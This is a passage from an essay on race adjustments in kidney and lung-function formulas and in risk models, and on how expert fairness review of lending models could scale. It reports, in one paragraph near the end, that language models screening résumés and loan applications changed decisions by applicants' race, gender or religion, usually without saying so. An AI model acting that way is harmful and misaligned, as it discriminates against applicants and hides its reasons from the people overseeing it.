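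Recent European data do not settle the matter. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of patients in England with moderate kidney disease, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. But deleting the race term from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy for Black participants. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared estimates with and without race in Amsterdam's HELIUS study. Under the equation with race, Surinamese participants of African descent and Ghanaian participants had estimates 3.2 to 4.6 points above those of participants without African ancestry. Under either race-free equation, the same participants' estimates were about 9 to 10 points below. The study did not show which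 estimates were closer to their actual kidney function.

Cystatin C may help resolve the dispute. The English study found no evidence that equations containing it were less accurate for any ethnic group. But in the study by Zelnick and colleagues, an equation based on cystatin C alone overestimated kidney function by 5.6 points in patients with GFR between 15 and 45, more than the equation with the race term did.

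The change is incomplete even in the United States. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for decisions about medication.

### Lung function

A spirometer records how much air a patient blows out and how fast. The doctor compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. From 2012, the most widely accepted reference values, those of the Global Lung Function Initiative, also depended on race, with separate equations for white people, Black people and two Asian groups. Race was again included because of an observed difference in averages. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* puts Black people's lung function at 12% to 15% below white people's after adjustment for age, sex and height.

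The race term here changes the expected volume against which a patient's measured volume is compared. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height, and a clinic counts anything below 80% of the expected volume as impaired. A Black man who exhales 2.9 litres reaches 83% and does not count as impaired. If the clinic instead uses an expected volume of 3.75 litres for both men, he reaches 77% and does. The same change moves a white man who exhales 3.1 litres from 78% to 83%, so he no longer counts as impaired.

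In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single "race-neutral" equation for interpreting lung function tests. Its values are a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains, so race still influenced the values, but a patient's race no longer determines which ones apply. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the switch made the recorded severity of disease worse for 22.8% of Black patients and milder for 19.3% of white patients. Hardly anyone moved in the opposite direction. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a more recent study at a hospital system serving mainly poorer patients, found fewer normal results among Black patients after the switch and more among white and Hispanic patients.

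Patient outcomes are better evidence of which labels are correct than such counts, which only show how many labels change. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises studies in which low lung function carried a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and in which race adjustment did not improve predictions of clinical events or complications after surgery. If those findings hold, the old equations treated part of a real health problem as normal for Black people. Pollution and other harmful exposures can lower lung function, so the average among people exposed to them is a poor standard for healthy lung function.

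No single equation serves every Black patient's interests, because a worse lung reading helps some patients and hurts others. A Black worker with damaged lungs may now find it easier to prove a workers' compensation claim, but the same reading could count against him if he applied for a job that requires strong lungs or needed an operation to remove part of a lung. The effects are reversed for white workers.

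### When leaving race out hides a risk

One general argument for keeping race in any formula it makes more accurate is that a doctor can always ignore an additional accurate fact, so on average the fact can't make her decisions worse for her patients. This argument holds only if the estimates are accurate at the values where decisions are made, the doctor acts for the patient's benefit, and classifying people by race does no harm in itself. The kidney equation failed the first condition near the transplant threshold, but other formulas may meet it.

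*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a case in which including race helps the patients whom its removal is supposed to protect. Models that predict bowel cancer use family history, which patients report themselves. In a study of 77,836 adults in the American South, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of white participants reported a relative with the disease, although Black participants developed it slightly more often. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history. The lack of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk when the patient is Black.

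Zink and colleagues fitted one model without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups. The figures below are the odds of developing bowel cancer within ten years. Each model's baseline is a white person with no reported family history, and everything else is equal:

| | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
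| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race gives too little weight to white patients' family history and too much to Black patients'. It also underestimates the risk for Black participants as a group. When Zink and colleagues flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those flagged were Black under the model without race and 74.4% under the model with it. If a clinic used such a list to decide whom to screen, removing race would mean fewer Black patients were screened.

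Prediction improved only slightly. The AUC for Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611, so both models rank individuals rather poorly. Poor records may not be the only cause, though the result held after adjustment for education, income and insurance. Zink and colleagues warn that race can worsen a model that learns from a biased label, and that better records would be preferable to adjusting for poor ones.

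The race term in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, while the one in the cancer model makes them look more at risk and brings care forward. A single rule for or against race in all medical formulas would get one of these cases wrong. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported in November that a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools, but Oza notes that dozens of tools still use race. Experts will have to examine these tools one at a time, with data on how each race adjustment changes results at the threshold where doctors act.

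### Images that contain more than the disease

Anyone can read the race term in a kidney equation, but a neural network that examines X-rays has no such term. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, notes that other programs can often recover protected attributes from a network's internal representations. Researchers call this encoding, and it doesn't show that the network uses the attribute for its diagnosis.

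A network that relies on an improper correlation is taking a shortcut. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with protected attributes, and a specialist can recognise them immediately. For example, earlier research found networks that relied on chest drains visible in X-rays. A radiologist knows that a drain means somebody has already diagnosed and treated the patient, so a network that relies on drains will miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.

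Age is harder to judge because it can be a real cause of disease. If a network finds a condition more reliably in older patients, it may be using age as a shortcut, or the signs may simply be clearer in older bodies. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. They train a network on two tasks at once, diagnosing the disease and predicting the protected attribute. In simplified form, training minimises

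diagnosis error + w × error in predicting the attribute.

A positive w rewards the network for encoding the attribute, and a negative w penalises it. Researchers can train versions with different values of w to see whether unfairness rises and falls with the amount of encoding.

Suppose three versions of a network encode age weakly, moderately and strongly, and their miss rates are 2, 6 and 11 percentage points higher for young patients than for old ones. The growing gap suggests that the network is using age as a shortcut. If the gap were 6 points in all three versions, age encoding would probably not be the cause, and removing it would not help. The developers would do better to check the labels or the image quality.

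Brown and colleagues applied the test in radiology and dermatology and found instances in which shortcuts did not cause unfairness. In those cases, erasing every trace of a protected attribute, as some demand, would have removed information without fixing the unfairness. Because the test compares networks that developers trained differently, it provides strong evidence about a kind of network but weaker evidence about the particular one a hospital has bought.

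Shortcut testing resolves a factual question that no radiologist could resolve by looking at images. A radiologist still has to judge whether a 6-point gap is tolerable when the disease really is harder to see in young people.

### Corrections of fact and changes in values

The kidney reversal was partly a correction of fact. Nobody had properly tested the explanation about muscle before the adjustment entered the equation, and the adjustment was wrong by a wide margin for many Black patients close to the transplant threshold. But anyone who read the paper in 1999 could see that the explanation was weak. The change around 2019 was that specialists objected more strongly to treating race as biology and worried more about the harm to Black patients. Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who supported the change, told Oza that it was "a really heated battle".

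The choice of a replacement depended still more on values. The task force accepted a larger difference in error between the groups in return for an equation that ignored race and split its errors between overestimates and underestimates. Experts could measure those errors but could not determine from the measurements which distribution was fair, so it probably helped that patients took part.

The lung reversal has better factual support, because race-adjusted values did not predict patients' outcomes any better than unadjusted ones. It also involved a judgement about what "normal" should mean when one group has worse health on average.

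Both corrections took years. The race term in the kidney equations lasted 22 years before the task force recommended removing it, and hospitals only began restoring lost waiting time in 2023. The race-specific lung values of 2012 lasted 11 years and continued a practice dating from the nineteenth century. Kidney specialists were slow even though they could measure the error in an estimate by injecting a tracer. A lender has no such test for the applicants it refuses, so a mistaken verdict by loan officers could last longer and leave less evidence.

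## Can expert review be done at scale?

The kidney task force had to rule on only one input, and its work ran into a second year. A lender's model can have hundreds of inputs, and the lender may retrain it every month. Whether expert review can keep up depends on how many rulings are needed and how many of them a program, a crowd or another model can safely make instead.

### Counting the verdicts

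A verdict here is a decision on whether a model may use an input, given how that input relates to a protected attribute. A model with 20 inputs, such as one trained on the German loans, needs 20 verdicts for sex. If the bank also protects race and age, and wants to cover combinations such as older Black women, it has seven sets of attributes (three single attributes, three pairs and all three together) and needs 140 verdicts.

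Free text has no list of inputs, but experts could judge the internal features that a language model forms when processing it. Marks and colleagues had to judge 67 such features in their small classifier of biographies. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists judged 723 candidate features. The table below assumes 700 features for free text, five minutes per verdict, three experts for each verdict because experts disagree, and a full review after each monthly retraining.

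| | Verdicts for sex alone | Verdicts for sex, race, age and combinations | Verdicts per year | Expert hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs | 20 | 140 | 1,680 | 420 |
| Free text | 700 | 4,900 | 58,800 | 14,700 |
| 2,000 inputs | 2,000 | 14,000 | 168,000 | 42,000 |

If a full-time expert works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing the smallest model takes about a quarter of one expert's time, and reviewing the largest takes 26 experts. The five-minute figure is a guess, though the lay people in Luo and colleagues' study spent nearly two hours on 20 inputs, or about six minutes each, including the time to choose metrics.

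The bank could avoid most of this work by reusing verdicts. Retraining the model doesn't change whether a postcode may count in principle, although it can change how the model uses the postcode. If only a tenth of the verdicts had to be reviewed again after each of the 11 later retrainings, reviewing the largest model would take 29,400 verdicts a year and about five people.

Other choices would add to the work. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 71 groups and combinations of groups, so judging each one separately would give experts about ten times as much to do. Experts might also need to review pairs of inputs, because two inputs can together reveal a group that neither reveals alone. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, which a patient panel could review, but 2,000 inputs form almost two million. A bank could therefore review a small model in full, but for a large one it needs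 a way to choose what the experts review.

### Screening the inputs

Lenders already do some of this sorting. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites earlier research which found that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Sharma, who works at the American lender Upstart, proposes a test for drawing up such lists. It divides an input's values into regions, for example ten of equal size, and finds the region where a protected group is most concentrated. It flags the input if the group's share of that region reaches

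T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the lender demands. B says how many times likelier members of the group must be than other people to fall in the region. If B is 19, a group that makes up half of all applicants must make up 95% of a region, and a group that makes up a fifth must make up 83%.

This catches proxies that an average would miss. In one of Sharma's simulations, the protected group made up 86% of the people in one region of an input, yet the input's correlation with the group was only 0.02. A lender that sorted by correlation would have put this input on its green list.

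The choice of B largely determines which inputs experts review. In census data from California, 29% of people without a high school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12% of everyone. With B at 3, the threshold is 28% and the test flags education. With B at 19, the threshold is 72%, so education would not be sent for review. Sharma suggests using inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. That is sensible, but the lender still chooses B, and a high value means it has less work to do and fewer awkward questions to answer.

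The test also examines one input and one group at a time. Sharma's simulations include two inputs that each pass the test but are jointly related to the group. Experts are least likely to notice this kind of dependence, so both the filter and the reviewers would miss it.

### Searching for groups that a model treats differently

Sharma's test requires knowing each applicant's group, or at least having an estimate of it. Algorithm Audit, the Dutch non-profit that runs commissions on disputed variables, offers a tool that works without this information. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested the tool on a case where the answer was already known.

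From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. To help choose whom to investigate, it used a formula that assigned points for age and distance from the parents' home, then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. A 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from her parents started with 65 points, which became 78 on the lowest vocational courses, enough to count as high risk, but only 52 at university. The formula did not use migration background, but in 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

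The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster whose members' results vary most, until the clusters would become too small, and then checks on fresh data whether the clusters differ significantly. For 214,599 students in 2014 it produced three:

| | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
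| Cluster 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

DUO's three inputs can be combined in 160 ways, but with clustering, experts would only have to consider three groups. The third group consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents.

But Holstege and colleagues estimated the last column of the table afterwards from national statistics, not with the tool. Without those figures, an expert would have learned only that the formula gave high scores to vocational students living near home, which anyone could see by reading the formula. The tool will find a cluster like this in almost any model that distinguishes between people, whether it does so for good reasons or bad. A person still has to recognise who is in the cluster, which someone who knows Dutch vocational colleges might well do. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point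 for human experts, which seems right.

The tool can also miss a small group that the formula treats badly, such as 1,000 students, because each cluster had to contain at least 5,000. The researchers also used a stricter significance test because they were testing several clusters. In simulations, this prevented false alarms but made real differences harder to detect. A test on three inputs gives little evidence about how the tool would work on a model with 2,000, where a cluster may have no description short enough for an expert to understand.

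Other software lets auditors explore groups themselves. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, reviewed six such toolkits against the needs auditors had described in interviews. The auditors didn't want to waste time on differences caused by chance, but also feared that focusing on obvious biases would make them miss others. None of the six toolkits reported confidence intervals for its bias measures, and only two automatically suggested groups to examine. In a test on income data, one suggested group was divorced Black women from the United States, whom an auditor checking only sex and race would not have examined as a group.

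### Referring doubtful decisions to a person

A model can also leave some decisions to people. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that does this when its prediction is uncertain or looks unfair. To find unfair predictions, it first searches for groups that get worse predictions than comparable people. For example, if it predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of other people with one, Black people with a master's degree count as a group at risk.

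For each person in such a group, the program finds the ten most similar people in the favoured group (white men, in the income data) and the ten most similar people outside it. If the shares with high incomes differ by more than 30 percentage points, the program treats the prediction as suspect. What happens next depends on the model's confidence:

| | Model confident | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|
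| Prediction not suspect | Keep it | Refer it to a person |
| Prediction suspect | Refer it to a person, with the reasons | Reverse it without review |

In the main tests, the classifier's target referral rate was one decision in five. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 applications a year would refer 2,000 of them. Reviewing these would take about 170 hours if one person handled each case and spent five minutes on it.

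The reasons give a reviewer something specific to judge. In one example, the model predicted low incomes for two Black women in their thirties who worked in management. Many of the white men most similar to the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let her prediction stand. The white men most similar to the second woman matched her in both, so a reviewer would have good grounds to override her prediction.

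Lenders and colleagues used US census income data to compare their method with the usual one, which refers only uncertain cases. The usual method made the groups less equal. It missed high earners at rates that differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. With their method, the largest difference between groups was 20 points, but accuracy on the cases the model decided itself was 80%, compared with 83% for the usual method.

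These figures leave out the referred cases, which no person reviewed, and Lenders and colleagues call for user studies. The experiment with European bankers and recruiters gives some reason for caution, because participants overrode an AI no more often when it openly used gender and nationality.

The bottom right cell of the table is a more serious problem for expert review. In these cases, the program reverses a decision because it looks unfair, and no expert judges whether it was. A smaller quota of referrals means more of these reversals, so a bank that cut its reviewers' hours would leave a formula to determine more often whether a decision is unfair. The program also misses rare patterns, because a rule must cover at least 1% of the records it searches.

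### Judging rules instead of cases

When many decisions go wrong for the same reason, experts could judge that reason once. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a system that looks for such reasons. Remi changes each person's protected attribute, along with anything that depends on it, and records whether the decision changes. It then learns short rules that describe the cases in which the decision changes.

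One of their examples is a simple program that hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. Ethnicity is not an input, but belonging to one ethnic group adds five places to the rank of an applicant's college. An applicant with 12 years' experience from the college ranked 16th scores −4 and gets the job. If she had belonged to the other group, her college would have ranked 21st, her score would have been −9, and the program would have rejected her.

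Among 30,000 simulated applicants, the decision changed with ethnicity in 2,250 cases, and 97 rules covered 98% of them. Under the assumptions used earlier, three experts would need about 24 hours to review the rules, compared with more than 560 to review the cases. A bank could also send new applicants who fit a rule to a reviewer. When Akash and colleagues used similar rules to block or change the decisions of neural networks, they removed between 40% and 70% of the discriminatory decisions. A reviewer who saw only the applicants who fit a rule would have missed the rest.

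Even 97 rules are more than an expert needs to review for this program, because all 2,250 cases have the same cause. An expert would clear them all or object to them all, depending on whether they thought college rank a proper ground for hiring. Working through the rules would mean answering that one normative question 97 times. The saving also depends on knowing how ethnicity affects college rank. The program's code specifies this effect in the example, but a bank would have to find it out.

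### Spot the difference

Untrained people are the cheapest reviewers. Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, showed students and colleagues plots of red and blue dots and asked whether the two groups looked different. The dots represented salaries for four combinations of age and experience, but the plots had no labels or units, and participants thought they were playing a game.

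Tupakula and Shamsuddin report that people often flagged the plot for older, experienced workers, the only one of the four plots where men's and women's salaries differed significantly. The *p*-value was 0.036, which would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The paper gives no number of participants, and it lists the same eight figures as average salaries in one table and prediction errors in another, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. People also found more bias when asked whether they noticed a difference than when asked whether the groups looked similar.

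Tupakula and Shamsuddin call this an early pilot, and better data might make the crowd look more reliable, but a standard significance test already does the same job with almost no effort. The plots also leave out everything an expert would use to decide whether a gap is justified, so a crowd could at most help choose what experts look at.

### Language models in the expert's place

Language models can read thousands of items overnight, and researchers have begun to give them parts of the expert's job. They do best at recognising something already defined. In *UNMASK* (2026), three models checked short texts for known misleading cues, and their answers matched a mechanical check 79% to 94% of the time. The models can therefore find known cues, but a loan officer also has to decide whether a cue is improper.

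*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had a language model replace the human judge in SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues for switching off irrelevant features. The comparison in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* shows how far such a judge can differ from experts. The psychologists discussed their disagreements and settled on 138 valid features out of 723. The language model kept 286, and 103 of these were also on the psychologists' list:

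| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 features, or 70%. A reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed with the psychologists on 81%, so the model is a poor substitute for them. It could still serve as a first filter. Experts who read only the 286 features it accepted would have 60% fewer to review, but they would miss 35 features, a quarter of those they would have accepted. That loss may be tolerable for some kinds of features, but a quarter would be a lot to miss if they were possible routes for discrimination.

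Models that predict which questions will be harder for one group are useful to exam developers because a prediction requires no test-takers. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained models on the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American schools. Across eight pairs of groups, the models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in differential item functioning (DIF). The models lacked the reading or listening passage for 37% of the questions, which may have made their predictions less accurate.

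Maeda and Lu also used SHAP to highlight the words behind each prediction. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the test was meant to cover, which they think may explain why human reviews of such questions are often inconclusive. The highlights could help a panel like ACT's, whose experts almost never find a cause. But if a developer automatically dropped every question with a highlighted word, the test would lose some of its intended content.

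It is harder to draw the causal graph on which a verdict about explanatory attributes depends. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to draw graphs from the names and descriptions of the variables. Asking the model about each pair of variables separately takes 55 requests for 11 variables and nearly two million for 2,000. In the paper's own method, the model proposes several complete graphs, then merges and revises them, which takes three requests however many variables there are.

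On a set of 11 variables about Alzheimer's disease, the new method produced graphs closer to a published reference than the older methods did. The reference graph has one path from sex to patients' cognitive test scores, through brain volume. Nagesh and colleagues checked whether sex affected the scores in each graph, and in which direction. The result differed from the reference in 12 of 15 runs, including all five runs of the new method, most of which had no arrow from sex. The most accurate graphs overall were therefore wrong about the path that matters for a fairness review. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and a current one might do better.

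Such an omission would matter a great deal in a method like the one in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026), where a language model draws the graph and a person chooses which paths are acceptable. An analyst might forbid sex to affect salary directly but permit an effect through education. She can apply one list of permitted attributes wherever it is relevant, which keeps the number of judgements small. This leaves the normative question to a person, which is what most of the four views recommend. But if the graph has no arrow from sex, the analyst will not get to decide whether its effects are acceptable.

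A language model standing in for experts may also be biased. In earlier experiments, language models that screened résumés and loan applications changed their decisions with an applicant's race, gender or religion, usually without mentioning it. A model with such biases could easily approve the same biases in the model it reviews. Loan officers at different banks make different mistakes, but if many lenders used the same model as a reviewer, its mistakes would recur at all of them.

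### Sampling what the filters pass

A bank can check any of these filters by having experts review a random sample of the items the filter passed, mixed with flagged items so that the experts can't tell which is which. If they object to none of 300 passed items, the bank can be 95% confident that they would object to fewer than about 1% of the rest. Reviewing those 300 items takes 75 hours of expert time if three experts each spend five minutes per item, and the flagged items take additional time. For the model with 2,000 inputs, if a filter passed 13,000 of the 14,000 verdicts, up to about 130 objectionable ones might remain.

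Because experts look at the sampled items one at a time, they would still miss inputs that identify women only in combination.
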